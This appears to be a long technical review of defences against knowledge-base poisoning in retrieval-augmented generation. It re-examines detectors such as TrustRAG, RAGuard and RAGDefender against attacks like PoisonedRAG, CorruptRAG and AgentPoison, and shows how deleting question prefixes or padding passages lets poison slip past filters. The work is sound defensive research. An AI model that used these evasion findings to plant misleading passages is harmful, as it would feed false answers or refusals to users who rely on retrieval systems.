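TrustRAG provides indirect evidence that a second stage can compensate for clustering's weakness, because the model's own knowledge stopped most of the single-passage attacks that clustering had missed. ZKIP might do the same for facts the model has not stored, if the retriever has found an honest passage containing them. Kumar and colleagues have written a test with two to four agreeing passages but have not published its results.

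*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) describes a suitable design for a fuller test. Its experiments use 100 HotpotQA questions and begin with five valid passages, which the researchers replace one at a time with PoisonedRAG passages. Running clustering, ZKIP and their combination at each step would show how many poisoned passages each method can handle. The first step, which has no poisoned passages, would show how many valid passages each method removes.

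## Are the reported detection rates evidence of real detection?

A detector can catch almost all the poison in an experiment and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm in normal use, because experiments usually contain a lot of poison, while an operator's knowledge base may contain very little.

Suppose a system retrieves 100,000 passages, of which 50 are poisoned. Its detector catches 95% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

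| | Retrieved | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages | 50 | 47.5 |
| Clean passages | 99,950 | 4,997.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,045 |

Only 47.5 of the 5,045 flagged passages, or 0.94%, are poisoned. If the system retrieves five passages per question, the poisoned passages could fill the context for ten of 20,000 questions.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of passages is poisoned, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them with a false-positive rate of $f$, the share of flags that are right is

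$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or one clean passage in 2,100, for half the flags in the example to be right.

*GuardRAG* reports that its filter removes at least 95% of poisoned passages on average and at most 10% of clean ones. Its tests use three or five poisoned passages per question and ten candidates. If five of the ten candidates are poisoned, about 90% of the passages removed at those rates are poisoned. If 50 passages in 100,000 are poisoned, only about 0.5% of the passages removed at the same rates are poisoned.

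### How researchers wrote the poison in their tests

This calculation requires the defence's false-positive rate. In their October 2026 preprint, Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. Only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

The omission can hide a large loss of clean passages. When Kumar and Sahaym ran their own version of TrustRAG's clustering stage on financial texts, it missed only 0.9% of the poison but removed 66.5% of the clean passages.

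They also checked how the poison in each evaluation was written:

| What the poisoned passages contained | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| The target question, word for word | 8 |
| No question, but an unusual length or repeated text | 5 |
| Optimised tokens or a rewritten genuine passage, without the question | 2 |
| Not clear from what the researchers published | 6 |

PoisonedRAG's released code adds the question prefix only when the attack runs, and the released archive of poisoned texts contains only the false statements. Two teams can therefore both report testing against PoisonedRAG when only one used passages with the prefix.

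Passage length can reveal poisoning just as easily. In the tests of D-SCAN, the attention-based detector, most poisoned passages had between 119 and 162 words, while every clean passage had 100. Kumar and Sahaym found that counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999 on those passages, higher than any score reported for D-SCAN. Passage length also enters D-SCAN's formula, so the detector may rely on length, though the published results neither prove this nor rule it out.

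Kumar and Sahaym propose two measurements that anyone can make before running a detector. Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include the whole target question, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean passages. For example, if 5% of clean passages have fewer than 26 words and 5% have more than 105, a 40-word poisoned passage counts towards the overlap and a 150-word one does not.

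They argue that if poisoned passages contain the whole question (a containment of 1) or have lengths outside the clean range, near-perfect detection is not evidence that a detector picks up anything subtler. A simple test on PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions supports this. A program that only checked whether a passage contained the question caught every poisoned passage, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

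### Removing only the question prefix

To measure how much detectors depend on the prefix, Kumar and Sahaym tested them on PoisonedRAG's original passages, then on the same passages with the prefix deleted. They used a knowledge base of 24,295 passages and retrieved ten for each question. These are the results at each detector's own threshold.

| Detector | Miss rate with prefix | Miss rate without prefix | False-positive rate with prefix | False-positive rate without prefix |
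|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for the question only | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| RAGuard (Cheng et al.) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 93.0% | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Removing the prefix reduced the share of poisoned passages retrieved for their target question only slightly, from 99% to 93%. Kumar and Sahaym expect a larger fall in a knowledge base of millions of passages, where more passages compete for retrieval.

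Among the published filters, deleting the prefix affected RAGuard the most. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced this filter, which relies partly on similarity to the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so it also lost much of its ability to rank the passages. Even with the threshold reset to allow a 5% false-positive rate in both cases, the miss rate rose from 21.6% to 79.6%.

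RAGuard's thresholds mean that its filter can flag up to 10% of clean passages. The filter removes any passage that fails at least one of three tests. Two of the tests flag scores in the most extreme 2.5% of a clean sample at one end of the range, and the third does so at both ends. Kumar and Sahaym measured an average false-positive rate of 9.8% across four knowledge bases.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because they rely mainly on similarity between passages, and PoisonedRAG's five passages for each question still resemble one another without the prefix. Like the prefix, this similarity is a feature of how the attack was written.

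*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the prefix. Its defence combined a filter for new texts, a second ranking of retrieved passages and a vote among three language models. On the full Natural Questions knowledge base, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%. In a control with no question prefix and more ordinary formatting, the filter blocked none of 500 poisoned passages, and the attack succeeded on 62% of questions with all three layers and 56% with no defence. Nearly all the protection in the first test had therefore come from the filter.

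### Length and the shuffled-word control

The same kind of test can show whether detectors depend on passage length. In Kumar and Sahaym's medical knowledge base, every poisoned passage was shorter than the normal range for clean ones. A program that only counted words separated poisoned passages from clean ones perfectly.

To remove this clue, they padded the poisoned passages with text from clean ones until the lengths matched. But adding ordinary prose also lowers a passage's average perplexity, as in the earlier example of strange tokens hidden in a long passage, so a perplexity filter could fail on the padded passages even though it never used length.

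Kumar and Sahaym separated the two effects by repeating the test with the padding's words shuffled. The lengths and vocabulary stayed the same, but the padding no longer read as normal prose. The table gives miss rates on the medical passages.

| Detector | Original poison | Padded with clean prose | Padded with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| RAGuard (Cheng et al.) | 0.0% | 51.9% | 0.0% |
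| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% | 40.5% | 15.1% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 0.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Word count only | 0.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The perplexity filter and RAGuard failed with clean prose but recovered completely with shuffled words, so length did not cause the failures. An earlier draft of the preprint presented the perplexity filter's failure as a main result, but Kumar and Sahaym withdrew that result because of the shuffled-word control.

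TrustRAG failed with both kinds of padding. It does not measure length directly, so the more likely reason is that different padding made the five poisoned passages less alike. RAGDefender's lower miss rate with shuffled words overstates its performance, because its false-positive rate rose from 5.5% on the original poison to 36.4%.

The clue a detector relies on also depends on the knowledge base. Deleting the question barely affected Kumar and Sahaym's scorer on medical texts but raised its miss rate by 42 percentage points on financial texts, where length had little effect. A researcher who ran only one of these controls could easily conclude that the detector relied on the passages' content.

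### A good ranking with a useless threshold

The scorer is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a passage is poisoned, using features such as its length and whether it contains the question. The program removes a passage if this estimate is at least 0.5. On the padded passages, this threshold did much worse than the scorer's ranking.

In an invented example, three clean passages score 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. Three poisoned passages score 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 before padding, and 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 after it. The AUROC is 1 both times because every poisoned passage scores higher than every clean one. A threshold of 0.5 catches all three poisoned passages before padding and none afterwards.

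With shuffled-word padding, the scorer still had an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its threshold of 0.5. The share of inserted poison that reached the generator's context rose from 0% to 94%. With the threshold lowered to allow a 5% false-positive rate, the scorer would have missed 32.1% of the poison.

The scorer had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so it treated the extra length as a sign of safety. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the length feature and retrained the scorer, the miss rate on these passages fell from 98.8% to 2.6% and the AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.999. These figures come from a separate set of training runs. A set of decision trees using all the same features missed nothing, so this neural network's failure does not show that every trained detector would behave the same way.

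Changing the threshold helps only if the ranking still helps separate poisoned passages from clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the length difference, the scorer's AUROC on medical texts was 0.503, about the same as guessing, and the decision trees reached only 0.571. Most attacks in that test would have failed even without detection, because the system retrieved only 18% of the edited poisoned passages.

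Easy tests also make it impossible to tell whether a threshold is a good one. If missing a poisoned passage costs $\rho$ times as much as removing a clean one, and the scorer's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

When a miss is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.048 instead of 0.5. On the original medical poison, switching from 0.5 to a threshold based on such weights changed no decisions, because the obvious clues had pushed nearly all the scores close to 0 or 1. In 12 of 26 tests, three ways of setting the threshold gave the same decision on every passage, although in a few of those tests two of the three were the same by design.

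The scorer's probabilities also depend on how common poisoned passages are. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on candidates of which 34.3% were poisoned. If only 50 in 100,000 passages are poisoned and nothing else changes, a passage with a score of 0.5 has about a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, rather than the 50% the score implies.

### The released filters on the released poison

In most of these tests, Kumar and Sahaym used their own versions of other people's detectors, which may differ from the originals. They also ran the released code for TrustRAG's clustering stage and RAGDefender on PoisonedRAG's released passages for 100 Natural Questions items.

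One test gave the filters five clean and five poisoned passages for each question. The other gave them only the five of those ten that Contriever ranked highest, which is closer to how the filters' own code runs.

| Filter and input | Poison removed, with prefix | Poison removed, without prefix | Poisoned passages left per question, with prefix | Poisoned passages left per question, without prefix |
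|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, all ten | 99.6% | 98.0% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% | 85.0% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| RAGDefender, all ten | 88.4% | 83.0% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% | 59.6% | 1.37 | 0.97 |

When given all ten passages, TrustRAG removed almost all the poisoned passages, with or without the prefix, and about 12% of the clean ones. This is good evidence that it can detect five similar passages when it has five clean ones to compare them with.

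The 99.0% for the top five passages is much weaker evidence of detection. With the prefix, an average of 4.79 of the five passages were poisoned, and on 86 of 100 questions all five were. TrustRAG returned an empty context on 84 questions. A program that deleted every passage would have removed 100% of the poison. The test contained only about 21 clean passages, so it can hardly show whether the filter keeps clean passages.

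An empty context is safer than five false passages, but any correct answer must then come from the second stage, which Zhou and colleagues designed to draw on the generator's stored knowledge.

RAGDefender has the opposite problem. For a single-passage question, it always leaves at least one passage, even if all five are poisoned, because it splits the passages into two groups and removes no more passages than the larger group contains. Kim and colleagues describe RAGDefender as independent of the components around it, but the amount of poison it left here depended heavily on which passages the retriever supplied.

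Without the prefix, Contriever's top five passages included an average of only 2.40 poisoned ones. The filters removed a smaller share of them, although RAGDefender left fewer poisoned passages because fewer were retrieved. Reports of a removal rate therefore need to include the number of poisoned passages retrieved and the number left.

### Limits of the re-tests

The comparison of PoisonedRAG's passages with and without the prefix is the strongest part of Kumar and Sahaym's evidence, because they wrote neither the questions nor the false statements. A rise of 57 percentage points in RAGuard's miss rate is also too large to dismiss as chance. The exact rates are much less certain:

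- Each combination of knowledge base and attack has only 40 test questions, and the knowledge bases contain 21,000 to 34,000 passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full Natural Questions set.
- The main tests use one small retriever based on MiniLM and no reranker.
- Seven published defences are re-implementations. Only the two filters above also ran as released code, and RAGDefender ran with a smaller embedding model than the one in its paper.
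- The researchers generated the poison for the medical, financial and legal texts from templates. GPT-2 perplexity caught most of the medical poison but none of PoisonedRAG's original passages, so the templates produce less natural text.
- Most thresholds come from 200 or fewer clean passages. With 200, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three most extreme scores.

Kumar and Sahaym's re-implementation of RAGuard cannot match the published description exactly. Cheng and colleagues set the similarity threshold using random passages from the knowledge base and flag anything in the top 2.5%. In a knowledge base of 2.7 million passages, about 67,000 fall in that range for any question, so following the description literally would remove everything the retriever returned. Their code presumably does something else. Kumar and Sahaym instead set the threshold using clean retrieved passages,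 which is sensible but may not give the same results.

Their code has also contained serious errors. An earlier draft gave DRS a false-positive rate of 94.5% on medical texts because they had calibrated it on too few passages. The corrected rate is 3.5%. A conference rejected a still earlier version, and they withdrew all its numerical results. They disclose these problems in detail, which makes the current preprint easier to check, but it still has not been peer reviewed.

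The two measurements, containment and length overlap, also do not predict how each detector will respond when a clue is removed. In 40 of 90 comparisons, the miss rate changed in the opposite direction from the prediction. The measurements are useful warnings about a set of test passages, but they cannot replace running the detector without the clue.

### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

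Even an accurate removal rate doesn't measure how filtering affects the model's answers. A filter may stop the attacker's answer from appearing on one question but cause it to appear on another, perhaps by removing a passage that contradicted it. An overall success rate reflects only the net effect of these changes.

To separate them in their October 2026 preprint, Dahal and Xiong collected four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. They kept the question, the attacker's answer and the generator the same. They ran the main tests with Contriever's top five passages and Llama 3 8B, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

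These are the numbers of HotpotQA answers that contained the attacker's answer as a string, with TrustRAG as the defence and one poisoned passage available for each question:

| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned retrieval | 60 | 60 |

The two 60s are not the same questions. TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 questions and introduced it on 20 others. If $P$ is the number prevented and $J$ the number introduced, the net reduction is

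$$N=P-J=20-20=0$$

The top row shows why clean retrieval also has to be tested. The attacker's answer can appear without an attack if it is a plausible mistake or if a genuine passage mentions it. TrustRAG increased these cases by 12. The effect of the attack, measured as the difference between poisoned and clean retrieval, fell from 43 answers to 31 only because the clean results got worse, so the fall is not an improvement.

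Without a defence, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 cases, but in 14 of them it also appeared with clean retrieval, so the raw count overstated how many answers the poison had changed. When Dahal and Xiong removed the poisoned passages and ran the generator again, the attacker's answer disappeared in 45 of the other 46 cases.

TrustRAG did much better with five poisoned passages available. On HotpotQA, it prevented the attacker's answer on 65 questions and introduced it on one, reducing the number of questions with that answer from 96 to 32. On Natural Questions, the number fell from 92 to 14. This agrees with the earlier finding that TrustRAG's clustering stage needs several similar passages.

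### Different scoring changes the best defence

String matching counts an attack as successful even when the answer rejects the false claim, so Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers whose labels TrustRAG had changed. TrustRAG appeared to prevent a successful attack in 20 pairs, and it did so in 16 of them. It appeared to introduce a successful attack in the other 20, but did so in only six. The remaining 14 answers questioned or rejected the poisoned evidence.

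They then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. They compared TrustRAG with KeywordAgg, a version of an existing defence that answers from each passage separately and combines keywords, and with a prompt telling the generator to be careful about unreliable evidence. The figures are out of 100 questions with poisoned retrieval.

| Test and scoring method | No defence | KeywordAgg | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
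|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one poisoned passage: string match | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, one poisoned passage: endorsed | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, one poisoned passage: string match | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| Natural Questions, one poisoned passage: endorsed | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| HotpotQA, five poisoned passages: string match | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
| HotpotQA, five poisoned passages: endorsed | 77 | 58 | 76 | 9 |

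With one poisoned passage on Natural Questions, KeywordAgg is the best defence by string matching, and TrustRAG is the best according to the judge. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG has no effect by string matching but prevents about two-thirds of the endorsements according to the judge. Many of its answers still mention the false claim but no longer accept it.

The cautious prompt worsened the results under both scoring methods when there was one poisoned passage. Su and colleagues also found that a sceptical prompt could make the same generator, Llama 3 8B, perform worse.

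The answers that the judge labelled uncertain do not explain TrustRAG's advantage. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, TrustRAG's total would rise to 18 if all 11 of its uncertain answers were counted as endorsements. That is still below KeywordAgg's total of 20, which includes none of KeywordAgg's uncertain answers.

Dahal and Xiong also labelled 100 answers themselves without knowing which defence had produced them. Five had no attacker's answer to assess. The judge gave a definite verdict on 69 of the other 95 and agreed with the human label on 64 of those. Dahal and Xiong deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample, so agreement on ordinary answers may be higher.

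The judge was much less useful for measuring correctness. With clean retrieval, it was uncertain about 147 of TrustRAG's 200 HotpotQA answers and 139 of its 200 Natural Questions answers. Exact matching is also unsuitable because TrustRAG often gave long explanations. The experiments therefore show that TrustRAG reduced endorsement of false claims, but not whether users still got good answers.

The defences were adapted to run in a common system, so the results may differ from those of the original versions. Groups of ten questions also shared poisoned passages, so the 100 questions provide less information than 100 independent ones would. The measurements can also be sensitive to software errors. Dahal and Xiong corrected an error in which their software had saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's responses. Using the full text raised its count on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage from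 23 to 60.

### When the wrong answer needs two passages

Dahal and Xiong also tested the defences on their attacks that combine an inserted passage with a genuine one. To check whether an answer needed both passages, they removed the inserted one, the genuine one or both, and left the rest of the context unchanged.

This kind of attack rarely worked as intended. Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer to 27 of 311 questions, but only seven of those answers required both passages. In 17 cases, the inserted passage alone was enough. Llama 3.1 70B gave no answers that required both passages.

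TrustRAG stopped six of the seven combined cases. But it also introduced the attacker's answer on 20 other questions, so the total number of attacker's answers found by string matching rose from 27 to 37. Counting only the seven combined cases would make the defence look very effective.

### A detector that works with one poisoned passage and fails with five

Some detectors use only retrieval scores. If four clean passages score about 0.7 and a poisoned one scores 0.9, the gap is unusual. But if all five passages are poisoned and score about 0.9, there is no such gap.

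Dahal and Xiong tested a detector of this kind, setting its threshold on 500 clean questions to give a false-positive rate of 1%. When the detector raises an alarm, the system declines to answer. The table shows how many responses containing the attacker's answer the detector stopped.

| Questions and generator | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
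| Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

Unlike the scorer with the padded passages, this detector could not be fixed by changing its threshold. On HotpotQA with Llama, its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. Even when Dahal and Xiong allowed a false-positive rate of 20%, none of the six detectors they tried stopped more than four of the 96 attacks with five poisoned passages. The pattern remained when they used the same length limit for all passages or switched from the dot product to cosine similarity.

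One of the other detectors used the lowest retrieval score in the context. With five poisoned passages, its AUROC was 0.000, meaning it ranked every poisoned context as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the rule would have produced a perfect score, but Dahal and Xiong did not reverse it because choosing the direction after seeing the attack would have fitted the detector to the test.

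Detection based on score gaps therefore fails at the numbers of poisoned passages where clustering works best. A paper that tested only one number could report nearly perfect detection for either method, depending on which number it tested.

### What a detection result has to report

A detection result counts as evidence only if readers can tell which clue the detector used and what it would do at its actual threshold. Kumar and Sahaym propose reporting rules for this, and Dahal and Xiong's matched conditions add the effect on answers. Together they call for:

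- **The poison as the retriever receives it.** Researchers should give its containment and length overlap, and release the complete passages, including any prefix that the code adds.
- **Results without each obvious clue.** These should include at least the question prefix and any difference in length, with a shuffled-word control for padding. Researchers should also check that the retriever still finds the edited passages and that the false claim is intact, because an edit that ruins the attack says nothing about the detector.
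- **Miss and false-positive rates at the deployed threshold, as well as AUROC.** The threshold must come from separate data, and readers need to know how many clean passages were used to set it. Comparisons between detectors should use the same false-positive rate.
- **Several amounts of poison, including none.** For each amount, researchers should report how many clean and poisoned passages reached the filter, how many remained and how often the context was empty.
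- **Answers with clean and poisoned retrieval, with and without the defence.** The report should separate attacks prevented from attacks introduced, and give correct answers and refusals as well as endorsements of the false claim.
- **The expected share of correct alarms at a realistic rate of poisoning.** If nobody knows that rate, a range such as one passage in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would show whether the detector could be useful.

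None of the 21 evaluations in the survey measured how both a filter's ranking and its decisions changed when the question prefix was removed.

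## Do detectors carry over to other attacks, datasets, retrievers and generators?

An operator who installs a published detector changes almost everything about the experiment behind its results. The knowledge base holds different texts, the retriever and generator are different models, and the attacker may use another method. A detector that worked in the experiment can fail after any of five changes:

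- A new attack may not leave the trace that the detector measures. A filter for improbable wording has nothing to find in fluent text.
- A new knowledge base changes what a normal passage looks like. Genuine contracts, for example, resemble one another more than encyclopaedia articles do.
- A new retriever changes which passages reach the detector, as well as any score calculated from the retriever's vectors or gradients.
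- A new generator has different activations, attention patterns and stored knowledge, so a classifier trained on one model's internal values may be useless with another.
- A new share of poison changes how unusual a poisoned passage is. This is why Dahal and Xiong's score-gap detector failed when all five passages could be poisoned.

Most papers report results on several datasets, but these results often don't show that a detector transfers. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the poison on each of three datasets, with its threshold set separately for each. An operator with a suitable sample of passages could probably set a threshold for their own data in the same way. To find out whether the fitted detector itself carries over, its developers would have to fit it on two datasets and run it unchanged on the third. The difference matters most for trained classifiers, because retraining one takes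 labelled poison from the new setting, which few operators have, while resetting a threshold usually takes only clean passages.

### How a threshold goes wrong

Many detectors place their threshold at a percentile of the scores of clean passages. In an invented example, a perplexity filter is set to remove the highest-scoring 5% of clean passages in an encyclopaedia. The logarithm of their perplexity has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is

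$$4.0+1.645\times0.5\approx4.82$$

Poisoned passages score 1.2 higher on average than clean ones in every knowledge base, with the same spread. The operator now moves the filter to other collections without changing the threshold.

| Knowledge base | Mean score, clean | Mean score, poisoned | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5% | 23% |
| Parts catalogue | 4.6 | 5.8 | 33% | 3% |
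| Plain-language help pages | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.2% | 67% |

The AUROC is 0.96 in every row because the filter ranks the passages equally well each time. Resetting the threshold to 5.42 for the catalogue and 4.22 for the help pages would restore the original error rates.

However, an attacker may write the same way for a different knowledge base. If the poisoned passages in the catalogue still average 5.2, the new threshold of 5.42 misses 67% of them. Clean passages from the new collection are enough to control the false-positive rate, but the miss rate also depends on how the attacker writes.

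### Medical, financial and legal texts

Both problems appear in Kumar and Sahaym's tests on three specialised collections: medical research, company financial reports and commercial contracts. They reset the thresholds for perplexity, RAGuard (Cheng et al.) and DRS using clean passages from each collection. TrustRAG's clustering stage used the same cut-offs throughout, and RAGDefender has no threshold to set. The table gives the miss rate first and the false-positive rate second.

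| Detector | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 6.2% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.5% | 55.1% / 0.0% |
| RAGuard (Cheng et al.) | 0.0% / 11.5% | 14.6% / 10.4% | 7.8% / 10.8% |
| DRS | 70.0% / 3.5% | 83.3% / 9.4% | 81.6% / 12.8% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.0% / 1.4% | 0.9% / 66.5% | 0.4% / 14.7% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% / 5.5% | 8.1% / 11.9% | 33.9% / 2.9% |

The perplexity filter almost never removed a clean passage, but it missed between 6.2% and 100% of the poisoned ones. TrustRAG caught nearly all the poison everywhere, but its false-positive rate was far higher on financial texts than on medical ones. Financial reports repeat standard wording, so their genuine passages may be similar enough to each other to exceed a fixed similarity threshold meant to catch poison.

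Resetting a threshold does not guarantee the intended false-positive rate either. With a target of 1%, DRS had false-positive rates of 3.5% to 12.8%. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated it on the top 50 passages for only 20 questions, and passages retrieved for other questions may score differently.

In the legal test, the researchers cut the contracts into clean passages of exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length stands out. If a law firm divided its contracts by clause instead, that clue would disappear, and the miss rates could change again.

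### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

RAG Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, is the widest comparison across attacks. Seven of its 13 attacks are meant to produce a false answer chosen by the attacker. Three make the system refuse chosen questions, and three make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. Its 15 datasets are five question sets and two expanded versions of each.

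Each attack type has its own 100 target questions in each question set. The standard system retrieves five passages using Contriever with cosine similarity and generates answers with GPT-4o mini, which also judges whether an answer is correct or the one the attacker wanted.

Two of the seven defences detect unusual passages, by perplexity and by vector length. TrustRAG combines detection with the generator's own knowledge. The other four do not remove passages:

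- Paraphrasing rewords the question before retrieval.
- InstructRAG has the generator explain how the passages support its answer, and fall back on its own knowledge if they are unhelpful.
- AstuteRAG has the generator write down what it knows and merge that with the passages.
- RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and combines keywords from the answers.

The table shows attack success rates for six of the attacks on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG-AK presents a false answer in the style of ordinary reference text. AgentPoison optimises a trigger phrase and adds an instruction to refuse.

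| Attack | Aim | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | Perplexity | Vector length | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| Injected instruction | False answer | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 88% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 89% | 89% | 4% |
| Blocker, instruction | Refusal | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 85% | 85% | 1% |
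| Blocker, model-written | Refusal | 87% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 88% | 87% | 1% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal | 99% | 4% | 8% | 49% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped almost all the refusals but left many of the false answers. An attack that causes refusals gives the generator no competing fact, so the generator can still answer from its own knowledge. RobustRAG did better than either against false answers and worse against refusals, so testing on only one type of attack would have led to the wrong choice of defence for the other. Paraphrasing did not affect black-box PoisonedRAG, but it halved AgentPoison's success rate to 48%.

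The vector-length filter was unlikely to detect attacks in this system, because attackers gain nothing from unusually long vectors under cosine similarity. The scoring formula also determines whether some attacks work. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never succeeded on Natural Questions with cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time with the dot product.

Perplexity filtering lowered the success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG only from 64% to 63%, although Kim and colleagues had removed at least 99.6% of that attack's passages with the same kind of filter. The two groups used different scoring models, Llama 2 and GPT-2, and may have set their thresholds differently.

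The two groups probably also tested different text. Zhang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG's released code, which starts its token search from the target question, whereas Kim and colleagues optimised 30 tokens that did not start as the question. A search that starts from a sensible sentence may leave more of that sentence intact, so one paper's results may not apply to an attack of the same name in another paper.

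The effectiveness of perplexity filtering also depended on the dataset. Against AgentPoison, it didn't reduce the attack's success rate on Natural Questions, but cut it from 100% to 57% on HotpotQA and to 40% on MS MARCO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of texts in each knowledge base, which makes it hard to find one threshold that works.

### What TrustRAG costs in another system

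TrustRAG kept every attack on the five original question sets at or below 11%, which is good evidence that it carries over to new attacks. But the benchmark probably suits TrustRAG's clustering stage. On HotpotQA, all of CorruptRAG's inserted passages reached the top five and filled it, so the researchers must have inserted five per question. CorruptRAG was designed to work with one passage, and clustering does worst in that case.

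TrustRAG's accuracy on clean passages carried over much less well. The runs with the Phantom attack give a rough measure of this, because the attack failed and the system answered almost as if it had not been attacked. In those runs, TrustRAG lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 82% on Natural Questions, from 97% to 59% on HotpotQA, from 97% to 69% on MS MARCO and from 99% to 58% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. According to the logs, its first stage often removed all five passages even when none was poisoned.

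In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, the full procedure never lowered accuracy on clean passages. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues left out questions that the undefended system could not answer. But Kim and colleagues, who did not select questions this way, also found a large loss. In their tests without an attack, using DPR, ten retrieved passages and Llama 2 7B, TrustRAG cut accuracy from 59.5% to 36.0% on Natural Questions and from 45.0% to 25.5% on MS MARCO. Operators should therefore measure this loss on the system they plan to defend.

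### More correct passages

Zhang and colleagues' expanded datasets add five or 30 passages per target question that support the correct answer. The table shows attack success rates with no defence. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG: original | 5 added | 30 added | CorruptRAG-AK: original | 5 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
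| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

For most of the original questions in Natural Questions, the retriever found only one passage that supported the correct answer. The added passages pushed poisoned ones out of the results. If each attack used five passages per question, the retrieval scores imply that the average number of PoisonedRAG passages in the top five fell from 4.8 to 2.4 with five added passages, and to about one with 30.

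With five additions, about two CorruptRAG-AK passages remained in the top five, slightly fewer than for PoisonedRAG, yet CorruptRAG-AK succeeded more than four times as often. Displacement therefore doesn't fully explain the results. Each CorruptRAG-AK passage does more damage, so more correct text is needed to outweigh it.

These drops overstate what an operator would gain from a larger knowledge base. GPT-4o mini wrote the added passages for the exact questions under attack, and the researchers put the question at the start of each passage. An operator does not know the target questions in advance, and ordinary passages would be less likely to reach the top five.

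A clustering detector can also flag the added passages as poison, because they share an opening and an author. On Natural Questions with five added passages, TrustRAG cut the success rate of another version of CorruptRAG from 14% to 6%, but it also reduced correct answers from 81% to 71%. The added passages had already provided most of the protection, and TrustRAG removed some of them.

### Detectors outside the setting they were fitted to

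Few developers have fitted a detector in one setting and tested it unchanged in another. GMTP comes fairly close to such a test because it is not trained on poisoned documents, although Kim and colleagues recalculated its threshold for each dataset.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the retriever with ColBERT, which compares the tokens of the question and the passage individually instead of reducing each text to one vector. On Natural Questions, GMTP removed 95.7% of the passages from white-box PoisonedRAG and all of those from Phantom and AdvDecoding, so it works with a very different retriever. However, all three attacks optimise tokens, and Kim and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least one-tenth of the average clean score partly because it caught these same attacks.

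The published averages give some idea of how a threshold borrowed from another dataset would perform. With DPR, relevant passages scored an average of 29.1% on Natural Questions, 33.7% on HotpotQA and 17.3% on MS MARCO.

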